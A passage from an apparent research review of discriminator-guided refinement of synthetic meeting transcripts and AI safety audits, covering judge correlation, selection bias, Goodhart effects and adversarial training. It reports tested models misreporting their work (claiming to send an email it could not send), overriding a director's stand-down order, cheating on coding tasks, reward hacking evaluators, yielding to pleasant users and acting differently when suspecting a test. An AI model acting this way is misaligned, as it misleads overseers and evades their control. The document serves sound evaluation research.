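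OSynth's judge is probably closer to this last case. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's repeated verdicts on a benchmark of answer quality had an agreement score of 0.977, where 1 is perfect. For that judge, 41% is probably far too high.

However, changing the order of the transcripts between rounds can let a draft pass by luck again. If the loop picks the order at random each round, a draft that beats the real excerpt only when the judge reads it second has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of being read second at least once in five rounds. Few drafts would benefit with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, because swapping the order changed its verdict in only 2% to 3.5% of pairs on two quality benchmarks. Many would benefit with Sonnet 4.5, which strongly favoured the second position in Menon's study.

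Adding a second judge helps less than the 5% suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge passes a poor draft with probability p, and their errors have correlation φ, both pass it with probability

$$p^2+\varphi\,p(1-p)$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation among nine models from seven families as they judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average of 0.39. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data, reports 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With p = 10%, these correlations give the following results.

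| Who must accept the draft | Correlation | Lucky pass in one round | Within five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 10% | 41% |
| Two independent judges | 0 | 1% | 5% |
| Two judges, different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% | 19% |
| Two judges, average pair (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% | 21% |
| Two judges, same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% | 26% |

The correlations come from other tasks, so the last three rows only indicate the likely size of the effect on realism. Adding a second judge roughly halves the number of lucky passes, and choosing one from a different model family reduces it a little further.

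Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping. A panel of k judges with an average correlation of φ is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation no panel could exceed about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

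Generating new drafts until one passes has a further limit. Let g be the share of drafts that are realistic, t the chance that the judge passes a realistic draft, and f the chance that it passes an unrealistic one. Among accepted drafts, the share that is realistic is

$$\frac{gt}{gt+(1-g)f}$$

If 5% of drafts are realistic, and the judge passes 90% of these and 10% of the others, only 32% of accepted drafts are realistic. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts yield more accepted drafts but not better ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) established this limit for computer programs that models write afresh until one passes a set of tests. Revision can get past the limit by raising the share of drafts that are realistic, but only if the critiques lead to real improvements.

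### Luck in the best score

Keeping the version with the highest score introduces a similar error, even if no version is formally accepted. For example, eight branches of an audit might each win 10% of comparisons in the long run. If a researcher compares each branch with 20 real transcripts, the highest of the eight scores will average about 20% by chance.

Ahlqvist and colleagues chose the most realistic of several branches in roughly this situation. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen branch's win rate fell from 25.8% to 17.6% when it was scored on comparisons that hadn't been used to choose it. The first branch of each audit won 13.7%, so choosing raised the win rate by about 4 points, and luck accounted for the other 8 points of the apparent gain. The remaining advantage over a standard audit held under all 63,504 ways of dividing the comparisons.

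The rise from 9% to 34% over sixteen rounds doesn't have this particular bias, because the selector compared versions of an action with each other and had no access to the real transcripts used for the final score. However, the selector was the same model as the final judge.

The problem can build up over many rounds. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. With 16 test items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 held-out ones, and with 256 the difference was 1 to 5 points.

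A loop like this can appear to make progress while the text gets worse. Suppose a revision lowers a transcript's true win rate by 5 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 5 points. About one time in six, the measurement will show an improvement, averaging 2.6 points, and the loop will keep the revision.

Hu and Tang could remove the average bias from a reported gain by scoring the starting and final versions on 64 items that the loop had never used, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. This scoring doesn't improve the final instructions themselves. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher.

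### Small changes and cycles

Many loops would also seem finished when revisions become very small. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. They measured each change as the edit distance (the number of characters to insert, delete or replace) divided by the length of the longer text. At the most deterministic setting, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract stopped changing much, usually within two or three rounds.

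The experiment started with real abstracts. Each revision moved them towards GPT-5.5's preferred style, and Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the tenth version to the original for all ten abstracts it judged. This is fine if the aim is clear writing, but if the aim had been realism, the loop would have made real text less realistic, even though the final versions were stable and approved.

Repeated revision can also end in a cycle. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had several models paraphrase sentences 15 times in succession. The paraphrases came to alternate between two groups of similar wordings, so each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. The average similarity to the version two rounds earlier, where 1 means identical, was lowest for Llama 3 70B, at 0.60. It was 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and higher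 for some Qwen models.

Switching between prompts or between four different models did not end the cycles. Raising the randomness of the output made the versions differ more, but they still alternated until the text became nonsense. When Wang and colleagues told a model to avoid both its current and previous wording, it settled into a cycle of three. Models also cycled when they polished paragraphs or made them more formal, tasks that are closer to refinement.

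In a loop with a discriminator, new criticism each round could break such a cycle or create one. Suppose the discriminator flags the recap at the end of a planning meeting, and the generator cuts it. The discriminator then flags the new version because nobody in the meeting could know what they had agreed, so the generator puts a recap back. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) found cycles like this when models repeatedly looked for bugs in a program and fixed them. Some loops alternated forever between a correct program and an incorrect one, so the result depended on the round in which the loop stopped.

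Whether a loop settles depends partly on how its designer words the instruction to revise. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated paraphrasing made texts converge in meaning, while repeated negation made them wander without stabilizing or cycling.

### Choosing a stopping rule

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared several stopping rules on the same sequences of drafts, in which a small model wrote and criticised answers to 60 difficult questions. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing over the fixed limit of six rounds, because the critic never ended a run early. The opposite happened with Claude in OSynth's early runs. Stopping after two revisions in a row that barely changed the meaning reduced the text processed by 38%, with no detectable loss of quality. But the first drafts scored about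 as well as the sixth, so the rule mostly cut rounds that had no value.

Picking the best round of each run would have raised the quality score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is the harder problem and is still unsolved. Some of that gain must be luck, because the same scores were used to pick the round and to measure its quality.

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a case study on advice for rice farmers, the average score from a panel of language models always peaked within one round of the round that human experts had identified as best. Individual models did so in 12.5% to 87.5% of cases, and the model that had written the advice did worst. The study proposes stopping when the best score so far no longer improves, and then having experts check the chosen version.

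Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest stopping early once an action is realistic enough, but did not test this. The results above support a more cautious procedure. However, the evidence for several of its steps comes from tasks other than writing transcripts.

1. Before running the loop, test the discriminator on unrefined drafts and real transcripts. If it accepts most of the drafts, use another judge, preferably from a different developer.
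2. Compare each draft with several real transcripts, in both orders. Set the pass mark at the win rate that real transcripts of the same kind achieve, which may be well below 50%.
3. Keep the best version so far instead of the latest one. Stop if no new version beats it for two or three rounds, or if the text returns to an earlier version.
4. Set the maximum number of rounds according to the budget, and record whether each transcript passed, stalled or ran out of rounds.
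5. Score the finished transcripts with a held-out discriminator, meaning a judge that had no part in the loop, and with real transcripts that the loop never used. Report this score rather than the one that ended the loop.
6. Compare the finished collection with a real one, for example by counting how many meetings in each end with a recap.

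## When satisfying the discriminator replaces the purpose

A discriminator's verdict can be consistent and not due to luck, yet still reward the wrong change. In the planning meeting, the discriminator twice flagged the passage about the late test keys. The generator could have prevented further flags by deleting the keys from the meeting. The meeting would then look more real, but it would no longer test whether a note-taking program can work out who is going to call the supplier, and a realism score would not reflect that loss.

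### What the score leaves out

Someone who orders a collection X of n transcripts wants each one to be realistic (R) and to do what its specification asked (A, for adherence). They also want the collection to vary as real transcripts do (V). With weights λ and μ for adherence and variety, the value of the collection is

$$U(X)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(x_i)+\lambda A(x_i)\big]+\mu V(X)$$

The loop instead raises the discriminator's score D(x), one transcript at a time. D is an imperfect estimate of R, and it has no term for A or V unless the designer adds one. The generator can therefore raise the score by giving up adherence or variety, or by exploiting D's errors without improving R.

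This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the loop keeps whatever raises the score, including some changes that damage things the score omits.

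How much damage to expect depends on how often realism and adherence conflict. Suppose that the possible revisions of a draft change realism by ΔR and adherence by ΔA, with averages of zero, standard deviations σ_R and σ_A, and correlation ρ. If the relationship is roughly linear, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta A\mid\Delta R]=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_R}\,\Delta R$$

With a correlation of ρ = −0.3 and equal standard deviations, revisions that raise realism by 0.20 lower adherence by 0.06 on average. With ρ = 0, they do not lower adherence on average. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, the correlation is usually negative in audits, probably because the event the specification requires is often the least ordinary thing in the transcript.

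*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem in a loop of prompted models. One language model edited essays, and a second copy of it rated each version and wrote feedback for the next. Over repeated revisions, the evaluator's ratings diverged from ratings collected from people, showing improvements that people did not see. The researchers called the effect spontaneous because it arose without any training or any instruction to game the evaluator. Its severity depended on the size of the model and on how much context the editor and the evaluator shared.

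Later work has found related failures in other loops. In OSynth's early runs, a single Claude model accepted its own meetings in the first round, so the score was wrong before any optimisation had begun. The inflated scores that Hu and Tang found for self-rewritten instructions came largely from luck. The results on transcripts add a different failure, in which realism does improve and something else pays for it. (Training the generator's weights against the discriminator makes all of these pressures stronger.)

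### Shorter meetings and missing topics

OSynth's transcripts originally became shorter in every round of refinement. Porada and colleagues don't say why, but the generator can fix most of the faults on Gemini's list by deleting an explanation, a recap or a neat handoff, which is easier than rewriting it. Gemini was also unlikely to detect the shrinkage, because the loop trims each draft to the length of the real excerpt before the comparison. If each round removed 10% of an average meeting of 2,900 words, about 1,700 would remain after five rounds. At the corpus's speaking rate, that would shorten the meeting from sixteen minutes to nine and a half.

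Porada and colleagues changed the prompt and made the loop reject revisions shorter than a minimum length. They calculate minimum, target and maximum word counts from the meeting's scheduled duration in the simulated calendar and a range of speaking rates. Sonnet also has to regenerate a first draft that falls below the minimum.

A minimum length does not ensure that a transcript keeps all its content. Porada and colleagues let Opus permanently delete a topic when Gemini judges that a meeting moves too efficiently from point to point. They deliberately ranked structural realism above complete content, though in the same prompt they tell Opus to preserve all key information. They forbid deletion only when a transcript is close to its minimum length, and then tell Opus to restructure the meeting instead. In the planning meeting, Opus could remove the discussion of keys, extend the conversation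 about door badges and stay above the minimum.

The harm is limited when the transcripts are used to test note-taking programs. The pipeline writes the answer key from the final transcript, so a program doesn't lose points for missing a topic that was deleted. The harm to the simulated company around the meeting may be greater. Its weekly plans assign decisions to meetings in advance and can schedule follow-up emails about them. If Opus has deleted a decision, the follow-up email will refer to something that isn't in the transcript. A check like the one in *EMSDialog*, which lists required medical terms that are missing from a dialogue, could catch such cases by comparing each revision with the planned decisions.

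Revising a safety test for realism may delete the material the test depends on. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* that most of their synthetic agent logs passed the realism check within three or four rounds, but that the loop at first deleted the behaviour the logs were meant to show.

### Audits that drift from their specifications

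Audits can lose their purpose more gradually. To measure this, Ahlqvist and colleagues had Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read each specification with the finished audit and score from 1 to 10 how well the auditor had carried out the specification. The score doesn't depend on whether the target misbehaved. It falls if the auditor leaves out part of the test or hints at the behaviour that the target is supposed to show unprompted.

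Average adherence in audits of GPT-5.5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 with standard Petri to 0.73 with cr2bo4, which uses two rounds of critique in each of four parallel chains. In the scoring guide's terms, this is a fall from nearly "excellent" to "good". Two of the audits that the researchers read failed completely because GPT-5.5 did routine work until the turns ran out and the test never took place.

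The losses were modest for the other three targets in that experiment. With Sonnet 4.6, adherence fell from 0.89 to 0.79 after sixteen rounds of critique, and choosing among parallel candidates without critiques didn't lower it. But Opus 4.7, like GPT-5.5, had a large loss in the version of the method that ranks drafts by token probabilities, where its adherence fell from 0.82 to 0.55 as the number of rounds grew.

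In the main experiments, these losses occurred despite three safeguards. The critic's prompt included the specification and told the critic not to advise against carrying it out. The auditor received a reminder each turn to make the test more natural without weakening it. After turn 15 of 30, a message told the auditor to get on with the test, and the critic's prompt no longer described delay as reasonable.

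Delay is probably a large part of the problem, because the method judges each action separately. At any turn, one more piece of ordinary work usually looks more real than the event the specification calls for. If a move towards the test won only 5% of its comparisons with ordinary work, there would be a 46% chance that the auditor had not made such a move after fifteen turns. The share of GPT-5.5's audits that used all 30 turns rose from 18% to 72% under refinement, which fits this explanation, although a slower and more detailed test would also take longer.

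#### Tracing the loss to the critic

When GPT-5.5 was the target, copies of it also criticised the auditor's drafts and chose between them, so any of these roles could have caused the fall in adherence. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the ten specifications most associated with falls in adherence in earlier experiments, ran eight rounds of critique per turn, and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques.

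The two models' critiques mentioned the audit about equally often, but about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the specific goal of the test into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. For example, one specification tests whether a coding assistant will obey an instruction not to change the tests. A critic that ignores this goal may advise the auditor to drop the instruction because few developers would write it, while one that considers the goal may advise moving the instruction into a list of contribution guidelines.

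Opus 4.8 also refused more often to give feedback once the scenario involved high stakes. Each refusal leaves the auditor's draft unchanged, which protects adherence but misses a chance to improve realism. Part of the recovery may therefore come from Opus 4.8 giving less feedback, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of its better-targeted critiques.

The content of GPT-5.5's advice evidently mattered more than its form. GPT-5.5 often supplied a complete rewritten action, which the auditor could paste in without checking it against the specification. When Ahlqvist and colleagues told the model to write only notes, the share of critiques with such a rewrite fell from 20% to zero, but adherence stayed low, at 0.43 compared with 0.49 before, which rules out pasted rewrites as the explanation.

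Ten specifications is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because their adherence had fallen sharply, so they exaggerate the typical loss. Choosing them this way could also make adherence appear to recover by chance in a new run. But any such recovery should have been about equal across all three swaps, and only one raised adherence.

#### Does drift explain the gain in realism?

An audit that abandons its test will look more realistic, so the higher win rates might come entirely from drift. To check, Ahlqvist and colleagues kept only the specifications where cr2bo4's adherence was no more than half a point below standard Petri's on the ten-point scale. The gains in realism remained on these specifications.

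After eleven rounds, the version that ranks drafts by token probabilities passed a stricter check, which covered only specifications on which adherence had not fallen at all.

| Target | Win rate, all specifications | Win rate, adherence held |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66% → 83% | 69% → 82% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 35% | 13% → 37% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3% → 11% | 5% → 14% |

This is good evidence that refinement does more than remove the test. It is weaker evidence that refinement is safe to use without checking adherence, because the specifications that passed were selected. For Opus 4.7, only about 40 of roughly 150 specifications are in the right-hand column. Language models also produced all the scores. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of evaluation awareness but had no human ratings of adherence.

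### A different test draws out different behaviour

An audit can follow its specification and still no longer measure the same thing. When Anthropic added the realism filter and rewrote Petri's specifications, most targets misbehaved about as often as before, but several models showed less unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody had requested. The drop was largest when both changes applied. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities for such actions now came later and were surrounded by mundane material, so some targets missed or ignored them.

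If a target can act on an opportunity only after noticing it, then

$$P(\text{acts})=P(\text{notices})\times P(\text{acts}\mid\text{notices})$$

Suppose that in the original audits a target notices a colleague's password 90% of the time and uses it in 20% of those cases, so it misuses the password in 18% of audits. If the auditor hides the password better and the target notices it only half the time, the rate falls to 10%. The target appears safer, but its disposition hasn't changed. Recording whether the target opened the file containing the password would help separate how often it notices the password from how often it uses a password it has noticed.

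Critique refinement changed the tests more broadly. Ahlqvist and colleagues had two models rate the auditor's contribution to each audit on eight characteristics, ignoring the target's behaviour. For every target examined, the refined audits had more detail and a slower build-up to the test, with less obvious harmful intent and less pressure to act. They were also longer, and the share that used all 30 turns rose from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6.

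The targets responded differently to these changes. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in standard audits was often drastic action under pressure, and the number of its transcripts with a high score for unprompted initiative fell from 13 to 5. Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with harmful requests that looked like routine work, and the number of its transcripts with a high score for this rose from 4 to 19. Opus 4.8 misreported its own work more often, with high scores rising from 5 transcripts to 14. In one refined audit, it told a director that it had sent a compliance notice to two people, but it had no email tool and had only written a file.

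A specification about a power station shows how this can happen without obvious drift. The target monitors emissions and has one tool that can alert the regulator. In the standard audit, GPT-5.5 finds that the plant has exceeded its limits and reported false figures, and it alerts the regulator. A director orders it to stand down, but when it learns that another false report is due in an hour, it overrides the order and sends a second alert. In the refined audit, the plant and the tool are the same, but emissions stay within the permit, no false report is under way, and GPT-5.5 can still reach the manager. It raises one internal alert and leaves the decision to management.

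GPT-5.5 behaved better in the refined audit, but it also faced a much weaker temptation. When Ahlqvist and colleagues kept only the audits with adherence of at least 8 out of 10, GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell by 0.42 points, almost the same as the 0.43-point drop across all audits. Audits that failed to test what they were meant to were therefore not the main cause of the drop. The drop still doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is less dangerous in realistic conditions, because an audit can score high on adherence and still present a weaker temptation.

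The opposite error is possible with Sonnet 4.6. Its higher score could mean that it suspected the cruder audits were tests and behaved well for that reason, or that a request with a plausible excuse persuades it more easily than a blunt one, whether or not it suspects a test. In the standard audit of a specification about nutrition, the user recites a dozen myths and throws in insults, and Sonnet 4.6 corrects every myth. In the refined audit, the user is sympathetic and complains once that a correction feels unfair, and Sonnet 4.6 gives way. People find it harder to contradict someone pleasant, and a model trained on human text may have the same weakness.

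Added realism can change the results even without a loop. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor a real open-source codebase and tested whether the target would cheat on impossible programming tasks. They used four pairings of auditor and target, with 20 audits in each condition. In the two pairings with Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the average cheating score on a scale from 1 to 10 was lower with the codebase, falling from 4.8 to 1.3 in one and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the other. In the other two pairings, scores were near the bottom of the scale even without the codebase, so they had little room to fall.

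Cheating fell in the same two pairings in which realism ratings rose. Targets may cheat less in convincing surroundings, but a fixed codebase also limits what the auditor can invent, and the auditor may have written tasks that gave the target less reason to cheat. Lower suspicion doesn't obviously explain the drop, because the judges found few remarks about testing in any condition. Kissane and colleagues, who also supplied real code but used other models, found that the rate of cheating hardly changed.

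A follow-up experiment supports the view that what the auditor reads shapes the test. Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract of a paper about a benchmark for this kind of cheating, and cheating scores rose. The abstract probably helped the auditor design tasks that invite cheating, since the target never saw it. A researcher who compares misbehaviour before and after a realism improvement therefore has to check that the auditor still poses the same problem.

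### One model as critic, selector and judge

In critique refinement, copies of the target model write the critiques, choose the winning version of each action and decide the final win rate. This is reasonable if the aim is to convince that particular model. But if the target is Sonnet 4.6 and it works from the false assumption that real users always make typing errors, its critiques will recommend adding errors, and it will favor versions with errors both when choosing actions and when judging the final transcripts. The win rate will rise even if a different model, or a person, would find the transcripts absurd.

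Only the win rate has this problem. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was a target in the main experiment, scored the other measures, including remarks about being tested. All four targets made fewer of these remarks in refined audits, although the change was unclear for GPT-5.5, which seldom made them in the first place. The human ratings described earlier agree with this, but they are not fully independent, because the rater could read the model judges' scores and explanations for each transcript.

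The best check on the win rate is the exchange of judges described earlier, in which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored each other's coding audits. Neither had helped refine the audits it scored, so each served as a held-out discriminator. Combining refinement with the real coding harness still gave the best result. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not repeat the exchange for the 149 specifications, so the rise from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6 depends on Sonnet 4.6's own judgement.

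A simple calculation would show how much of a gain depends on the judge. Let W_in be the win rate under the loop's own judge and W_out the rate under a held-out one. The share of the gain that transfers is

$$T=\frac{W_{\text{out}}^{\text{after}}-W_{\text{out}}^{\text{before}}}{W_{\text{in}}^{\text{after}}-W_{\text{in}}^{\text{before}}}$$

If a held-out judge's win rate rose from 12% to 20% while Sonnet 4.6's rose from 10% to 26%, half of the gain would transfer. A low T wouldn't prove that the gain that didn't transfer was spurious, since models differ in what they flag as suspicious. But it would mean the audits had become convincing mainly to the model that helped write them.

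The held-out judge also has to be good at the task. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared candidate judges of evaluation awareness with the human ratings on 65 transcripts. The average of Opus 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.25 at best, and its scores were two to three points too low on the ten-point scale. If GPT-5.4 had been the only judge, many audits in which the target plainly voiced suspicion would have seemed free of it. Opus 5 also agreed better with the human scores when it rated only evaluation awareness than when it filled in Petri's whole form of 40 ratings.

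Two judges can still miss the same faults, as the correlated errors in Kohli's study of nine models suggest. OSynth's design is stronger here because people made the final comparison after Gemini guided the revisions. But even human readers will miss faults that appear only across many transcripts.

### A thousand copies of one good meeting

Suppose that after many rounds the loop produces one version of the planning meeting that wins 60% of its comparisons with real meetings. A developer who needs a thousand meetings copies it 999 times. Because a collection's win rate is an average, the thousand copies also score 60%, which is higher than the roughly 50% that a thousand real meetings would score. A held-out judge that also reads one synthetic meeting at a time would not detect the duplication.

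The fault is in the averaging. Let Q be the distribution that the synthetic transcripts come from. Their average score satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[D(x)]\;\le\;\max_x D(x)$$

and a collection reaches the maximum by consisting entirely of the transcript with the highest score. Adding any transcript with a lower score reduces the average, even if it is the only one in which somebody loses their temper. This is the collapse that the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes for a generator facing a fixed discriminator.

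Giving each transcript its own specification prevents exact copies, but a working pipeline can still produce a thousand meetings on different subjects that all unfold in the same way. Each could pass for real, though anyone who read ten would recognise the pattern.

#### Judging in batches

The remedy from adversarial networks is to show the discriminator several samples at once. In PacGAN, a 2018 method, the discriminator receives a pack of samples that are either all real or all generated, and classifies the pack as one or the other. A pack of two is enough to expose the copied meeting, since two real meetings are never identical.

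Larger packs also reveal incorrect proportions. Return to the earlier assumption that 10% of real meetings end with a recap, and suppose that the loop has removed recaps from all synthetic ones. The best strategy for a discriminator that can use only this cue is to call a pack real if it contains a recap and synthetic otherwise. It errs only when a real pack happens to contain none. With equal numbers of real and synthetic packs of size m, its accuracy is

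$$1-\frac{0.9^{m}}{2}$$

| Meetings per pack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 94% |

A fault that is almost invisible in a single meeting becomes obvious when the discriminator reads twenty together. The discriminator can also give feedback the generator can use, such as that none of these meetings ends with a recap and a few should.

*SynSmith* (Apartsin and Aperstein) adapts the idea to a loop of prompted language models that writes short labelled texts, such as customer-support messages, to train classifiers. In each round, the loop produces 16 texts and seven critics comment on them. Another model then rewrites the generator's prompt, rather than the texts, to address the complaints. One critic is shown a pack of real texts and a pack of synthetic ones, and must identify the synthetic pack and name the patterns its texts share. If every message opens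 with "Hi team", the new prompt might tell the generator to vary its openings.

The critic also compared packs of real texts with other packs of real texts. On the customer-support messages, its accuracy was 56%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The critic picked the synthetic pack 53% of the time for the full system and 58% for a version with only three critics. The results varied by 8 to 10 points between runs, so the full system has at most a slight advantage. This comparison also has the problem of shared criteria, because the final check used the same kind of critic that had guided the full system's prompts.

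Apartsin and Aperstein used a more independent test: they trained classifiers on the synthetic texts and scored them on real ones. When they removed one critic at a time, the results indicated that the pack critic had contributed to the classifiers' accuracy. On a set of questions from bank customers, however, seven critics did no better than three. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts and also served as every critic, so the experiments provide little evidence about what a stronger model would notice in a pack of long transcripts.

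Another of the seven critics keeps a list of banned phrases. It proposes phrases that occur in the synthetic texts but in none of the real ones, and a program checks each one by counting. The list grew to about twelve entries over three rounds. This catches stock phrases that reappear from batch to batch, but it can also ban ordinary language when the real sample is small. In the customer-support experiment, the critics had 30 real messages, and a phrase that occurs in 2% of real messages has a 55% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. If the generator then avoids the phrase, the synthetic collection lacks wording that real customers use.

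Judging packs of whole meetings or agent logs would be expensive, and Kissane and colleagues found that groups of logs often exceeded the discriminator's context window. A batch judge could instead read only part of each transcript, such as the last twenty lines of ten meetings, or a table of features that a program has counted. It would also need real transcripts on subjects similar to those of the synthetic ones. Otherwise it could often tell OSynth's meetings from AMI's by topic alone, since most AMI meetings are about designing a product.

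#### When the corrections become the pattern

A fixed list of corrections may itself create a uniform style. Opus's checklist requires the same four features, such as a detour and an abandoned clause, in every OSynth meeting it revises. All four occur in real meetings, but not always together. If each occurred independently in 60% of real meetings, only 13% would have all four. Nearly every revised OSynth meeting should have all four.

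This is an inference from the prompts, not a measured result. Porada and colleagues do say that the random choice of company, staff and projects is their only source of diversity, and that this would become a limitation in a larger dataset. That choice varies what the meetings are about, but the same checklist shapes how people talk in all of them. Gemini and the human readers would have had difficulty noticing any resulting similarity between transcripts, since each comparison showed them a single synthetic excerpt beside a real one.

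The problem would be easy to fix. The loop could draw a different checklist for each meeting, including each item about as often as it occurs in real meetings of the same kind. About one meeting in ten would then keep its recap, and the discriminator's prompt would have to allow it.

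## Training the generator against the discriminator

In a prompted loop, the discriminator's feedback affects only one transcript, and the generator starts the next one with the same tendencies as before. Training on the discriminator's score as a reward changes the generator's weights and therefore everything it writes afterwards, so both useful corrections and the effects of the discriminator's mistakes persist.

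Suppose a discriminator scores planning meetings slightly higher when somebody complains about the coffee machine. In a prompted loop, this flaw matters only when a draft happens to include such a complaint. During training, drafts with a complaint score slightly above average, so each update makes complaints a little more common until every meeting has one.

### The verdict as a reward

Let G_θ(x | c) be the probability that a generator with weights θ writes transcript x from specification c, and let D_φ(x) be the probability that a discriminator with weights φ assigns to x being real. Training adjusts θ to maximise

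$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G_\theta}\big[D_\phi(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(G_\theta\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the generator for moving away from the model it started as, G_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the score. Text consists of discrete tokens, and there is nothing slightly different from the word "keys" for the gradient to point towards. The generator therefore has to learn by trial and error. It writes several transcripts x₁, …, x_n from the same specification, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Leaving out the penalty, the update is

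$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(D_\phi(x_i)-\bar D\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log G_\theta(x_i\mid c)$$

where D̄ is the average score and η is the step size. The discriminator's own update raises V, the objective of adversarial networks given earlier:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\eta'\,\nabla_\phi V(D_\phi,G_\theta)$$

If only the generator's update runs, the discriminator stays fixed, and the generator that maximises J is

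$$G^*(x\mid c)\;\propto\;G_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{D(x)/\beta}$$

This formula shows how a small flaw grows. Suppose that one meeting in a hundred includes a complaint about the coffee machine, that the complaint raises the score by 0.3, and that β is 0.1. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a complaint by e³, or about 20, so 17 meetings in a hundred then include one. If β is 0.03, almost all of them do.

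Researchers tried adversarial training on dialogue well before today's chatbots. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained one model to write replies and another to tell them from human ones, and used the second model's output as the first one's reward. According to *DIAL*, training was unstable, and the first model needed regular training on human replies to steady it. Text generators of that period also tended to improve quality by repeating a few safe sentences, which reduced variety. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) report that researchers largely abandoned the approach once large language models arrived. Their work is part of a recent revival, mostly in user simulators, which write only the user's side of a conversation.

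### A discriminator beaten in 75 steps

Gul and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce real users' messages from WildChat. The resulting simulator sounded fairly natural but often wandered off its task or ended the conversation too early. They then used reinforcement learning to keep it on task, with the reward

$$r=r_{\text{quality}}\,\big(r_{\text{coverage}}+r_{\text{naturalness}}+r_{\text{termination}}\big)$$

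The quality term is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts writing the assistant's replies, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the user's messages express. The termination term is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after covering every sub-goal, and -0.2 if it ends the conversation sooner. Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise.

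The discriminator was ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier about a twentieth of the simulator's size. It read the task and the user's messages but not the assistant's. When Gul and colleagues included the assistant's messages, the discriminator could identify every simulated conversation, because the assistant in the simulations wrote in a different style from the ones in WildChat. Like the speaker names in OSynth, this difference in style was a shortcut, and the simulator would have learned nothing from a discriminator that used it.

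In early experiments, the discriminator stayed fixed after its initial training. The simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps, or about 38,000 simulated conversations at the batch size used in the main experiments. It did so by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak to prevent this, since β was only 0.001.

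The discriminator had learned to distinguish real users from the fine-tuned simulator, whose faults included wandering. Its training data probably contained few simulated users who packed a whole request into one long message, so it had not learned to treat such messages as a sign of simulation. The reward pushed the simulator toward outputs that were rare in the discriminator's training data and that the discriminator judged unreliably.

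### Retraining every 25 steps

To correct this, Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator every 25 steps during a 156-step run. Half of the training data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in the run. The discriminator learned the simulator's new patterns from the recent conversations, and the older ones kept it able to detect patterns that the simulator had stopped producing.

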